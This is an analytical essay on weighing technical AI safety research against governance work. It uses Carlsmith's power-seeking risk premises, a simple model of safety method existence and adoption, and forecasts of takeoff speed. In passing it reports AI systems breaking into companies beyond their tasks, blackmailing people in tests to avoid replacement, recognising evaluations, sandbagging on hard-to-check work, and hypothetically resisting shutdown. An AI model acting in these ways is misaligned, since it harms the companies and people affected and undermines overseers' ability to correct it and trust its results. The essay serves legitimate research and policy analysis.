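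The systems in the first premise outperform the best humans at something that brings power, such as science, hacking or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and model the world well enough to predict what they would gain from power over people. Technical safety work doesn't make such systems less feasible. Governments could delay them by restricting chips or banning large training runs, which would lower the probability that they are feasible by any given date. Carlsmith's 65% estimate for this premise now looks much too low, since the agents that hacked companies in the summer of 2026 already come close to this description.

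Carlsmith put the second premise at 80% because he expected planning and strategic awareness to help with many of the tasks people want done. The other 20% covers a future in which collections of specialised systems do those tasks instead. Governments can weaken the incentive to use autonomous systems by making developers pay for the harm they cause, and engineers can weaken it by building specialised tools that work as well. Companies already sell agents for programming and much else, so the 20% also looks out of date. Anyone who considers the first two premises settled can drop them and multiply Carlsmith's other four probabilities, which gives about 10%, twice his original total.

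Most technical safety work bears on the third premise. Carlsmith expected safe systems to be hard to build because developers select for behaviour they can measure, without directly controlling or understanding a system's aims. He gave the premise a probability of only 40% because training strongly against visible power-seeking might help a lot, tests should reveal many faults before release, and only a system with rather specific incentives would hide its faults from testers. Governance can also affect this premise somewhat, because an unsafe system looks less attractive to a company that would face lawsuits or regulatory action for using it.

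The fourth premise sets a threshold of a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith gave this premise a probability of 65% because he doubted that many developers, some much less careful than others, would coordinate. If the careless ones start using risky systems, the rest come under pressure to follow. He left a 35% chance of avoiding such damage largely because of warning shots, smaller failures that could alert people in time to prevent a big one. Rules that bind every developer would lower the 65% most directly, though regulators would need technical tools to detect failures while they are still small.

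In the fifth premise the damage has already happened, but people may still be able to regain control. That would take both kinds of work, because a legal power to shut down data centres is of little use if the system has copied itself elsewhere, and someone needs the authority to press even a reliable off switch.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group known for its pessimism about AI, expects people not to act on any warning. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he describes Covid-19 as a $10 trillion warning about pandemics and predicts that governments will not even ban experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith replied that people had reacted strongly to much smaller nuclear accidents, such as Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. The break-ins of 2026 are a small test of the two views. The blog post *My P(doom)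 is 17.42%. Here's Why* (2026) counts them as a reason for more hope because companies and officials paid attention, but it still gives only a 30% chance that people would identify a misaligned system and stop it from taking over.

The sixth premise is a judgement about what makes the future valuable, so neither kind of work can change it.

Lowering a premise's probability by ten percentage points reduces the total risk most when that premise is among the least probable. Lowering the third or the fifth from 40% to 30% reduces the total by a quarter, from 5.1% to 3.9%, while lowering the fourth from 65% to 55% reduces it only to 4.3%. On Carlsmith's figures, research that makes alignment easier and preparations that make recovery more likely are equally valuable if each lowers its premise's probability by ten points for the same money.

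Carlsmith was unsure of his numbers, and the total ranged from about 1% to about 40% when he tried optimistic and pessimistic values for the premises. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to above 10%, but his note gives no new values for the premises, which would be more useful to a funder than the new total. Raising the first premise to 100% would bring the total only to 8%, whereas doubling the fifth from 40% to 80% would bring it to 10%. Carlsmith told Soares that he had been thinking of raising the fifth, because a world in which AI does a trillion dollars of damage may already be close to losing control. If much of the increase came from the fifth premise, recovery after a large failure is less likely than he first thought, and preventing the failure matters more.

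Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked superforecasters about the same premises. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* gives their final figures, from May 2023, as 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%, in order. They put the risk of the whole sequence at 1%. They were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the difficulty of alignment, at 58% against his 40%. They were more optimistic about the later premises, especially in giving a 5% chance that a trillion-dollar failure would grow into the loss of human power. Someone who accepts their total should therefore want good evidence that the monitoring, legal authority and shutdown methods that the 5% depends on will exist, because the forecasters thought the technical problem was more likely than not to be hard.

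### Whether multiplying steps makes the answer too low

Multiplying a chain of probabilities can make almost anything look unlikely. Soares pointed out that people who want to sound reasonable tend to put each step near 50%, so three steps give 12.5% and six give about 1.5%, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two. Soares's own estimate was also lower with more steps, at 77% with three and 69% with six, although his opinion hadn't changed.

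Eliezer Yudkowsky, also of MIRI, had earlier named this error the "multiple stage fallacy". According to Max Harms, an alignment researcher there, Yudkowsky identified three faults. Forecasters overlook other routes to the same outcome, avoid extreme probabilities, and don't adjust enough when they assume that the earlier steps have happened. The last fault is the hardest to avoid. If alignment has proved hard and AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, then AI is probably unusually dangerous or institutions are unusually weak. Forecasters should raise their probability for the fifth premise accordingly, but it is hard to imagine such a world vividly enough to do so.

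The superforecasters' figures are consistent with this complaint. Their six probabilities multiply to about 0.2%, a fifth of the 1% they gave for the whole sequence. But the figures are medians, and the product of medians need not equal the median of the individual forecasters' products, which may explain some of the gap.

Carlsmith's main reply is that some outcomes do require several things to happen. A prediction that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you deserves a very low probability, and merging the steps would hide the reason. He thinks catastrophe from misaligned AI requires at least three separate things: powerful AI has to arrive, alignment has to be a real problem, and people have to fail to solve it. His three-premise version also gives about 5%, though he concedes that by then he was used to thinking in six premises.

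Soares would rather split survival into steps. In his example, humanity needs at least twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. Probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% then leave only a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith answered that humanity might survive without meeting all three conditions, so the calculation overlooks other routes to survival, just as splitting doom into steps can overlook other routes to doom. In Harms's example, a forecaster gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving advanced AI in each of the next hundred years, which implies a 63% chance of catastrophe within the century. Splitting either doom or survival into steps tends to make it look less likely.

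The links between the steps are a good reason to doubt Carlsmith's total, though the number of steps is not enough to reject it. The links also affect the split between technical safety and governance work. Suppose a world where alignment is hard would also handle the other problems badly, so that the fourth and fifth premises should each be 90%. The total rises to 16%. Lowering the third premise by ten percentage points then removes 4 points of risk, while lowering the fifth by ten removes less than 2. On Carlsmith's original figures, the two reductions were equally valuable. The correction Soares wants therefore favours solving the technical problem beforehand over recovering from a failure.

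A shared cause can also make several premises less likely at once. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for catastrophe needs a strong version of instrumental convergence, and that none of the leading defences establishes one. If he is right, the third, fourth and fifth premises are all much less likely, because misaligned systems might do damage without trying to disempower anyone. The break-ins of 2026 give some support to a weak version, since to complete a task, agents took access that nobody had given them. But breaking into one company to complete one task is still far from seeking lasting power over humanity.

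### A model with two quantities

Carlsmith's chain leaves out the possibility that alignment turns out to be easy but a careless developer skips the easy method. If alignment is easy, the third premise is false and the chain ends there. Carlsmith acknowledged such cases in his exchange with Soares, but doubted that they and similar omissions made up as much as half of the risk. Even a quarter of the risk would be enough to change how a budget should be split between technical safety and governance work.

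A simpler model, made up for illustration, includes that route. Let *s* be the probability that a working safety method exists in time. Let *a* be the probability of adoption if it does, meaning that every developer whose failure could cause the catastrophe uses the method. Suppose that humanity is safe only if the method exists and all these developers adopt it. Then

Risk = 1 − *s* × *a*

If technical work raises *s* by a small amount Δ*s*, the risk becomes 1 − (*s* + Δ*s*) × *a*. Subtracting this from the original risk gives

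Reduction from technical work = *a* × Δ*s*

Governance work can raise *a* directly, for example through a law that makes the method compulsory. It can also delay dangerous systems, which gives researchers more time and so raises *s*. If the gain in adoption is Δ*a* and the extra time adds Δ*s*′ to the chance of a method, then

Reduction from governance work = *s* × Δ*a* + *a* × Δ*s*′

This leaves out a term in Δ*a* × Δ*s*′, which is tiny when both changes are small. According to these formulas, research is worth more when developers are likely to use what it produces, and rules that require a safety method are worth more when such a method is likely to exist.

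### Equal risks and opposite priorities

Both cases below have a 55% risk of catastrophe. In the first, there is only an even chance that anyone will find a safety method, but if someone does, every developer will almost certainly use it. In the second, a method will almost certainly exist, but there is only an even chance that every developer will use it.

| | *s* | *a* | Risk now | Risk with ten points more on *s* | Risk with ten points more on *a* |
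|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The method is in doubt | 0.5 | 0.9 | 55% | 46% | 50% |
| Adoption is in doubt | 0.9 | 0.5 | 55% | 50% | 46% |

When the method is in doubt, raising *s* by ten points cuts the risk by 9 percentage points, while raising *a* by ten points cuts it by 5. When adoption is in doubt, the two figures are reversed. In the first case, research reduces risk more per dollar as long as raising *s* by ten points costs less than 1.8 times as much as raising *a* by the same amount.

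Extra time for research can reverse the answer. Suppose that in the first case a technical grant would add five points to *s*, which cuts the risk by 4.5 percentage points. A governance grant of the same size would add five points to *a*, which by itself cuts the risk by only 2.5 points. If the governance grant also wins a delay that adds three points to *s*, it cuts the risk by about 5.4 points, more than the technical grant does, even though the missing method is the main problem.

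A risk of 55% is much higher than most estimates in the surveys because the model assumes that every missing or unused method leads to catastrophe. An unsafe system might never seek power, or people might stop it. If only one such failure in ten led to takeover, the risk in both cases would be 5.5%, but research would still be 1.8 times as valuable as adoption work in the first case. The balance between the two kinds of work therefore depends on how much of the risk comes from missing methods and how much from unused ones, while the total probability determines how much either kind of work matters.

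Starting from the first case, suppose researchers find that alignment is harder than they thought, and *s* falls from 0.5 to 0.3. The risk rises to 73%, and adding a point to *s* now reduces it three times as much as adding a point to *a*. If instead companies turn out to be more reckless than expected, and *a* falls from 0.9 to 0.54, the risk also rises to 73%, but adding a point to either one reduces it by almost the same amount. Someone who hears only that experts have raised their estimates to 73% therefore can't tell which kind of work should get more money.

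Real forecasters also reach the same total for different reasons. Two reviewers of Carlsmith's report each put the overall risk at about 2%. The first gave only a 30% probability to aligned systems being much harder to build than misaligned ones, but if they are, 95% to a trillion-dollar failure and, after that, 75% to humans losing power. The second gave 80% to alignment being that hard but only 10% to a trillion-dollar failure, because warning shots and feedback would probably prevent one. On the first reviewer's figures, little would prevent a catastrophe if alignment is hard, so the best chance is to make it easier. The second reviewer's low total depends on people noticing early failures and acting on them, which favours incident reporting and the authority to withdraw a dangerous system. They also disagreed about timing, with the first giving 10% to the report's first premise and the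 second giving 90%.

### Where the outcome is open

Technical safety and governance work both do the most good when success is neither hopeless nor assured. Ben Garfinkel, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, built a talk around this point at the EA Global conference in London on 20 May 2023. His slides, *Catastrophic Risks From Unsafe AI*, distinguish three kinds of scenario. In a "bumper" scenario, named after the bumpers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutter, things turn out well whatever anyone does. In a "waterfall" scenario (a "shipwreck" in Alexander Saeri's written summary of the talk), catastrophe comes whatever anyone does. In a "tightrope" scenario, careful action can prevent catastrophe. Garfinkel advised people who work on catastrophic risk to plan mostly for the tightrope scenario, and Saeri's summary adds that this holds even for someone who thinks that scenario unlikely.

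Arithmetic with odds supports the advice. Suppose one unit of effort always multiplies the odds of success by 1.5. Odds of 1 to 1 become 1.5 to 1, so a 50% chance rises to 60%. A 90% chance rises only to 93%, a 99% chance to 99.3%, and a 1% chance to 1.5%. The same effort therefore adds ten points when the chance is 50%, but less than one point when it is 1% or 99%.

This strengthens the earlier result. When the method is in doubt and adoption stands at 90%, a unit of technical work cuts the risk by 9 points and a unit of governance work cuts it by about 1.6. The table compared ten extra points on each quantity, but the last ten points of adoption may be much harder to gain than ten in the middle. A law that makes the one remaining careless company adopt the method might be an exception, so the assumption about odds is only a starting point.

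The advice also implies, surprisingly, that people with very different values of p(doom) can have reason to make the same choices, because p(doom) matters here only to the extent that someone can still change it. Suppose one person gives 80% to the waterfall, 15% to the tightrope and 5% to the bumpers, while another gives 5%, 15% and 80%. If catastrophe is 50% likely on the tightrope, the first person's p(doom) is 87.5% and the second's is 12.5%. But both think their work matters only on the tightrope, which they both give 15%. If they also agree about what would help there, they should spend the same amount on the same projects.

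In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Alex Bates put the best estimate of the risk at about 1.6%, but warned that averages mislead when the uncertainty about each step spans several orders of magnitude. For example, an average risk of 10% might mean that every plausible world has a one in ten chance of catastrophe, or that one plausible world in ten is doomed and the other nine are safe. Safety work could reduce the risk a lot in the first case but hardly at all in the second.

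It isn't obvious where the tightrope scenario ends. For Garfinkel, that depends on how much protection the world turns out to need. He lists three kinds of protection, which are safety knowledge, defences against dangerous systems, and constraints on developers, and notes that each can partly replace the others. Good tests might make strict licensing unnecessary, for example, while strict licensing might make up for poor tests. If modest constraints are enough, the world is close to the bumpers scenario, and if only impossibly strong ones would work, it is in the waterfall scenario. People who agree on the technical facts but disagree about what governments could ever accept will therefore place the world in different scenarios. Harms is very pessimistic about the present course but hopes that a global ban will buy time for alignment research. On that view, the tightrope scenario consists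 almost entirely of worlds in which governments agree to such a ban.

Planning for futures in which catastrophe is neither certain nor ruled out also tempts people to choose one that favors their own work. An interpretability researcher can easily imagine such a future in which interpretability decides the outcome, and a lawyer can easily imagine one in which legislation does. Each should estimate how likely that future is, then compare it with the futures in which the other's work matters.

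### When the two quantities move together

The two-quantity model is least reliable when a change in *s* also changes *a*. Multiplying them is correct as long as *a* means the chance of adoption if a method exists, but a project rarely affects only one of them. Carlsmith describes the main link, which some researchers call an alignment tax. If a safe method is expensive or makes a system less capable, careful developers fall behind careless ones unless someone coordinates them all.

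Suppose that in the first case the extra ten points on *s* come entirely from expensive methods, which have only a 50% chance of adoption instead of 90%. The risk then falls from 55% to 50%, and technical work loses its advantage over governance. Technical research could also raise the chance of adoption by making a known method cheaper. In the second case, where a method probably exists already, such research might raise *a* from 0.5 to 0.6 and cut the risk by 9 points without any new law. A funder who finds that adoption is the weak point should therefore compare engineering projects with policy projects before moving money into governance.

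The same circumstances can also raise or lower both quantities. A company that takes the danger seriously is more likely both to fund alignment research and to use the results. Carlsmith told Soares that the underlying difficulty of alignment and the quality of society's response look largely unrelated. That is plausible, but *s* also depends on how much effort people make and how long they have, and a competent society would provide more of both. Greater pessimism about governments is therefore probably a reason to lower *s* a little as well as *a*.

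Adoption is also a matter of degree, but the model treats it as all or nothing. Harms warns that one power-hungry system could hold humanity hostage with a weapon able to kill everyone, even if the vast majority of advanced systems were aligned. In that case the number of developers matters a lot. If three developers each have a 90% chance of using the method, and decide independently, the chance that all three use it is 73%. With ten developers it is 35%. Limiting access to the necessary chips could then raise *a* considerably by reducing the number of developers, without making any of them more careful. But if one leading company's well-aligned systems could detect and stop a rival's rogue system, adoption by that company alone might be enough, and *a* would be 90% however many rivals it had.

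## What follows if alignment is easy, hard or in between

The case for governance work is strongest if alignment is either easy or nearly hopeless. If it is easy, good methods will exist with or without another research grant, and the remaining danger comes from what people do with AI. If it is so hard that nobody will solve it in time, governments have to slow or stop development. In between, more research could determine whether a method exists. As a funder's probability of catastrophe rises, her spending on technical research should therefore increase when she goes from thinking alignment easy to thinking it moderately hard, then decrease if she decides it is nearly hopeless.

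Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, drew a scale of how difficult alignment might be, which many people in the field now use. Near the easy end, alignment is about as hard as building a steam engine. Further along is the Apollo programme, and at the far end is the P versus NP problem, which computer scientists have failed to solve for decades. Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, thinks the Apollo level is very possible and is somewhat sceptical of the P versus NP level.

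### If research will not finish in time

MIRI took up the alignment problem around 2003 and, twenty years later, largely gave up hope that anyone would solve it in time. *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (Bourgon, 2024) explains why it put policy and public communication ahead of research. Soares had already written in 2020 that the research programme MIRI began in 2017 had "largely failed". Meanwhile, politicians and the public were taking the danger more seriously than MIRI had expected. Yudkowsky's TIME article calling for a worldwide moratorium on large training runs was the most visited page on TIME's website for a week. Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, opened a US Senate forum on AI by asking those present for their probability of doom.

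Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, thinks its new strategy of policy work is very unlikely to save humanity, but that every other plan MIRI knows of is even less likely to. This is the right comparison, but its result depends on how extreme the pessimism is. Suppose again that a unit of research multiplies the odds of finding a method in time by 1.5, and that a unit of campaigning adds one percentage point to the chance of a halt. A halt would then give researchers an even chance of success.

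| Chance of a method without a halt | Points added by research | Points added by campaigning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 5% | 2.3 | 0.45 |

On these made-up figures, a pessimist who gives research one chance in a thousand of working should campaign for a halt, but one who gives it one chance in twenty should fund research. MIRI's view has hardly softened. In a May 2026 blog post, it still called catastrophe the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods (MIRI, 2026). Its governance team had already proposed a treaty-like remedy in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

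A halt has to end eventually, unless humanity gives up advanced AI for good. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, also from MIRI, favour a halt but list "not a complete strategy" among its drawbacks. They would lift it once people had justified confidence that further development would not cause a catastrophe. They expect that to take years or decades of work, and they say the field lacks even a theoretical roadmap. Somebody has to do that work and design the tests a regulator would use to judge whether it was finished. The halt may also get harder to enforce over time because, as Barnett and Scher note, more of the world's existing computers will become powerful enough for dangerous projects if algorithms keep improving.

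Soares and Yudkowsky would rather enhance human intelligence first, for example by running human minds as software, and leave alignment to the enhanced people. Regulators would then not have to make the difficult judgement of when AI is safe enough. But enhancing people is also a technical research programme, and some readers of Bourgon's post had doubts about it. One thought uploading minds was many decades away. Another feared that even a kind person who was sped up to live through millions of subjective years could accidentally destroy everyone else.

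The likely length of a halt determines when a funder should pay for research. If the halt will last indefinitely, people can build up the research field after it starts. If it might last only two years, or collapse after an election, researchers have to be ready when it starts. A short or fragile halt seems more likely than a permanent one, so even a pessimist has reason to keep some technical teams going. In a note to Bourgon's post, a dissenter within MIRI made the related point that MIRI should keep doing substantial research but aim more of it at safety standards and measurements that regulators could use.

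### If alignment is easy

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes an optimistic scenario in which existing training methods are already largely sufficient for alignment. The main risks would then be misuse, the effects of automation, and shifts in power between countries. Anthropic said that in this case it might turn towards helping policymakers.

Some people who expect alignment to go fairly well worry most about who will hold power. A dictator today depends on soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders. AI systems that obey their owner could take over those jobs, so success at alignment might make a coup easier. People could also lose influence gradually if companies and governments hand over one decision after another to AI because it decides faster and more cheaply. Better alignment research would do little about either problem, but laws on who may command such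 systems, and for what purposes, might do more.

Neither danger is a takeover by misaligned AI. If there is good news about alignment, someone who wants to prevent only such a takeover should mainly spend less on the whole problem, while someone who wants to prevent every permanent loss of humanity's prospects should move the money to governance.

Misaligned takeover also remains possible if alignment is only as hard as building a steam engine. Hubinger doesn't expect developers to fail if they only have to train away faults they can easily detect. He may be too confident, because a company in a race might still skip the easy method. The method could also need adjusting for each new model, as early steam engines did. Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot allegedly crashed his 1769 steam-powered vehicle into a wall. Later engineers could learn from that failure, but a developer whose new system escapes before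 anyone finds the fault may not get another try. Rules that make every company test each new model and leave time for repairs would reduce both dangers.

A weak point of the optimistic case is that its evidence comes from systems that people can still supervise. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, is more optimistic than he has ever been, but he writes in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because they can read a model's output and understand what it did. Once models do things that people can't follow, developers will have to improve them against scores that nobody can fully check. Anthropic warned in 2023 that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. A funder who believes that alignment is easy therefore has reason to keep paying for research that could show it isn't.

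### The 2024 debate over putting governance first

Both extremes came up in a 2024 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do the most good with their money and careers. The post that started it, *Safety-concerned EAs should prioritize AI governance over alignment*, gave three reasons. Much alignment research also makes AI more capable. Outsiders can contribute less because the most advanced models are inside a few companies. And if an outsider finds a safeguard, a company racing its competitors may not spend the time and money to use it.

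One supporter added that alignment had turned out harder than people used to think. To another commenter, it seemed much easier than people had expected in 2015. He said language models could already reason about the world and explain what shutting them down would mean, yet they generally did what people intended and didn't resist shutdown. A third replied that easier alignment also favoured governance, since the post's conclusion would follow whether alignment was hard or came by default.

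The reply is correct about the two extremes, but it leaves out the cases in between. Suppose one funder thinks there is a 40% chance that alignment is easy, a 20% chance that it is in between and a 40% chance that it is hard, while another puts these chances at 10%, 80% and 10%. Both expect the same difficulty on average, but the first should lean towards governance and the second towards technical research. A funder therefore needs to know how her probability is spread across the three cases, as well as the average.

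The optimistic commenter said in his answer to the reply that if alignment is hard, governance should ensure that people can delay AI until they have good reason to trust it. If it is easy, he said, governance should keep AI from rogue actors and make a catastrophic war less likely. These goals require different work, so inspectors who can verify a ban on large training runs would do little to stop a president from misusing an obedient system. The first funder can't assume that one governance grant covers both of her extremes. She may have to divide the money again or look for projects that help in both cases, such as giving regulators independent access to companies' models.

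The commenter's evidence was soon out of date. Leike writes that most early models trained heavily with reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, would blackmail people in tests to avoid being replaced. Anthropic then added examples of good behaviour and new training exercises, and this kind of misconduct fell to almost nothing from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards. That is better evidence for optimism than the earlier good behaviour, because developers found a fault and fixed it. It also counts somewhat against the post's claim that companies won't adopt safeguards, since Anthropic adopted this one. But the fix was simple and came from Anthropic's own staff, so we still don't know whether its rivals would adopt an expensive one developed by outsiders.

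### If research can decide the outcome

In a 2023 essay, Anthropic argued that the case for technical work is strongest in an intermediate scenario, where catastrophe is plausible but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. At the easier end of this scenario, developers would keep improving existing training methods, while at the harder end success might depend on interpretability. In a "near-pessimistic" case, people would focus on safety research and halt AI progress in the meantime.

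Hubinger gives a more detailed account of what could make alignment hard. In early 2024 he set out three ways a model could learn the wrong aims and gave a probability that each would be catastrophic. By November 2025 he had some evidence on them.

| How the wrong aims could arise | Hubinger's estimate in early 2024 | His view in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict huge amounts of text | 5–10% | 1–5%, because larger models have not shown the problem |
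| Later training that brings out a misaligned character | 10–15% | It happens, but so far in forms that people can easily detect |
| Training by reward on long tasks in the real world | 20–25% | Still the most worrying, and developers have barely begun such training |

The last of these has the clearest link to power-seeking. Suppose a developer trains an AI chief executive by rewarding it for a company's profits over several years. The system will do better if it gathers money and influence and prevents anyone from switching it off. If it has aims of its own, it also has a reason to behave well during training, so that its developers don't change those aims.

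Researchers can already study this. Hubinger proposes deliberately building small misaligned models, then testing which methods expose or correct the misalignment. He also wants more interpretability research, because although a more capable model can deceive a test more convincingly, he sees no clear reason why it would get better at doing so without thinking about the deception. This research could change the outcome if alignment is at the Apollo level of difficulty. At the steam-engine level, developers would probably manage without it, and at the hardest end of the scale it might achieve nothing.

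Leike's evidence fits the middle of the scale too. Anthropic measures alignment partly by having one AI system try to provoke bad behaviour in a model while another judges the result. On that measure, its models improved a good deal between May and November 2025. But Anthropic spent much of that year trying to supervise models on difficult tasks with no clear right answer, and Leike says it made little progress. The results suggest that some alignment problems respond to ordinary effort, but that supervision on such tasks, the problem that matters most for superhuman systems, is still unsolved.

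Anthropic now wants a slowdown as well as research. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that on 30 November Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei still believes that people can build AI safely, and he called stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable". But he asked for mandatory testing and for a way to block models that reach certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) notes that OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails. In the terms of the 2023 essay, Anthropic has moved part of the way from the intermediate scenario towards the near-pessimistic one. Its position is coherent, because extra time makes researchers more likely to find a method that works.

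It is also the position that suits Anthropic best. Anthropic says its work would make little difference in an optimistic scenario, and that nobody should build very advanced AI in a pessimistic one. Only an intermediate scenario gives a safety-minded AI company a strong reason to continue, and Anthropic had just raised $81 billion on the stock market. A funder should give more weight to Anthropic's experiments than to its judgment of how hard alignment is.

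Anthropic's formal assessments have become a little less reassuring. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged the risk that misaligned actions by Anthropic's models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe "very low, but not fully negligible". In a 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic again judged the overall risk very low, but higher than for earlier models, and said it would have to reduce risks faster to keep them low.

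### Whether safety research can make things worse

The case for research in the middle range holds only if the research doesn't do more harm than good. The 2024 forum post disputed this on the grounds that alignment research brings powerful AI closer. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to give answers that people rate highly. The technique made models better behaved and also much easier to sell.

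Anthropic replied in 2023 that later safety methods could not have existed without this one. The company also thought developers would have a reason to invest in alignment research if it made their products more valuable. Both claims are plausible, but neither shows how much sooner dangerous systems will arrive, and the forum post doesn't measure it either.

A funder can at least work out how far a project would have to bring dangerous systems forward before it did more harm than good. Suppose a project adds two percentage points to the chance of having a safety method in time, but brings those systems forward by one month. If an extra year would add six points, losing a month takes away half a point, and the project is still well worth funding. The harm would cancel the benefit only if the project brought the systems forward by four months. Few single grants could do that, though one that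 produced a technique for making AI profitable in a new industry might.

The objection is therefore more useful for choosing among technical projects than for rejecting them all. Anthropic distinguishes research that makes models behave better from research that checks whether they are aligned. Companies have a commercial reason to fund much of the first kind, so a donor's money may do little except speed it up. They have less commercial reason to look for hidden aims, and what they find can give a company or a regulator a reason to stop.

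Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, make a more radical argument. They imagine a climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will let her climb higher first, so it would be kinder to refuse. They argue that AI safety measures may work like the chalk. The argument has four premises:

- A serious failure, such as one that kills at least 10,000 people, will happen at some point.
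- The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result is likely to be.
- Safety measures put off the first failure until AI is more powerful.
- People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety measures will always work, because every measure depends on fallible people and equipment, and near-perfect safety takes precision that destruction does not. Even measures with a good chance of success could increase the expected number of deaths. Suppose that without safety measures a weak system kills 10,000 people. With them, there is a 99% chance that nothing goes wrong and a 1% chance that a powerful system kills everyone. The expected number of deaths is more than 80 million with the measures and 10,000 without.

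But that calculation assumes the small disaster ends the climb. If companies then continue and face the same risk of a large disaster, refusing the safety measures has led to 10,000 deaths and prevented nothing. Cappelen and colleagues answer that the same reasoning applies to every later climb. Their answer holds only if AI without safety measures always fails while it is still weak, and if people then stop or start again from the bottom. Events in the summer of 2026 suggest otherwise, because after agents broke into other companies' systems, pressure for a slowdown grew but developers did not go back to weaker models. The longest delay Amodei has firmly promised is six weeks, and he said no particular incident had prompted it.

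The argument is right that a safeguard good enough to reassure customers but too weak for the next model could lead a company to release that model sooner. It applies much less to a test that persuades a company to stop, because the company then doesn't go on to more dangerous models. Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on some AI research and limits on hardware as possible consequences of their view. A funder who finds their view convincing should therefore move money from stopgap safeguards to governance and to tests that could trigger a halt.

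### What new evidence would change

Nobody can train a system on every situation it will meet, so evidence on how far alignment training carries over to new situations could change the minds of both optimists and pessimists. Hubinger wants researchers to learn to predict how far it will carry over, partly by studying cases where they can check the result.

If training a model to be honest in one kind of task also made it honest in very different ones, someone who thought alignment was hopeless should assign some more probability to its being only moderately hard, and shift some money to technical research. Someone who already thought it was moderately hard would mostly learn which kind of training to study next. Neither could conclude that the same training would work on systems that people can no longer check.

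If training instead improved behaviour only in the situations it covered, that would count against the view that existing methods are nearly sufficient. An optimist should then spend more on research, but a pessimist would have little reason to change anything.

Good test scores may also become less reassuring if models get better at detecting when they are being evaluated. Hubinger saw signs of this improvement in November 2025.

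Leike considered whether Anthropic's models appeared better aligned because they could recognise tests. His team removed training data that had made Claude Opus 4.5 more aware of tests, and the final model was both less aware and less misaligned. He concluded that test awareness explained little of the improvement, but said he couldn't speak for other companies' models. If models do become much better at recognising tests, money should move within technical work from behavioural tests to interpretability. Governance would suffer too, because a law that lets companies release any model that passes a behavioural test could allow the release of misaligned models that recognise the test.

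Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes problems in ordinary work rather than dramatic misconduct. On tasks that are very hard to check, such as conceptual writing, AI systems often seem to barely try. Anthropic's difficulty in supervising tasks without clear answers points to the same weakness. This is a particular problem for Leike's plan to build a model that is as good as people at alignment research and let it work out how to align something smarter, because much of that research depends on judgement, though some has measurable results. If models produce work that only looks finished, a company could wrongly believe it had solved alignment, and the faster AI progresses, the less time anyone will have to find the mistake.

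## Adjusting for the speed of AI progress

People who say that AI is moving fast may mean that expert-level AI will arrive soon, or that AI will improve very quickly after it arrives, which is called a fast takeoff. These are separate predictions. Someone could expect AI to match human experts in 2027 but take another ten years to far surpass them, while someone else could expect expert-level AI no earlier than 2040, followed by a takeoff of only a few months.

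The arrival date of expert-level AI determines how long people have to prepare, and takeoff speed determines how much they can still discover, build or negotiate afterwards. If expert-level AI is a year away, a research programme that needs four years to produce anything is a poor choice unless takeoff is slow.

New evidence can move forecasts of AI's arrival date and takeoff speed in different directions. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes changes to the forecasting model of the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the AI 2027 scenario. The model now assumes that a better training method improves AI only after a company has used it in a training run. This change made very fast takeoffs less likely in the forecast, while the group's expected arrival dates moved slightly closer in the same update.

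### How automated AI research could speed itself up

The main argument for a fast takeoff is that automated AI research creates a feedback loop, in which AI systems that are better at research produce even better ones sooner. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, argue that this loop could keep accelerating AI progress even without more computer chips.

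Diminishing returns work against the loop, because researchers find the easy improvements first. A simple model shows when each force wins. Suppose the number of chips is fixed, and AI systems do all the research, with an output proportional to the efficiency of their software. Let *r* be the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. To double efficiency again, the researchers need 2^(1/*r*) times as much new effort as they needed last time, but they now work twice as fast. So

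Time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2

If the first doubling takes six months, the next three take:

| *r* | Second doubling | Third doubling | Fourth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2 | 4.2 months | 3 months | 2.1 months |

Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. Eth and Davidson think the record of research on algorithms suggests the loop could overcome diminishing returns, which in this model means an *r* above 1.

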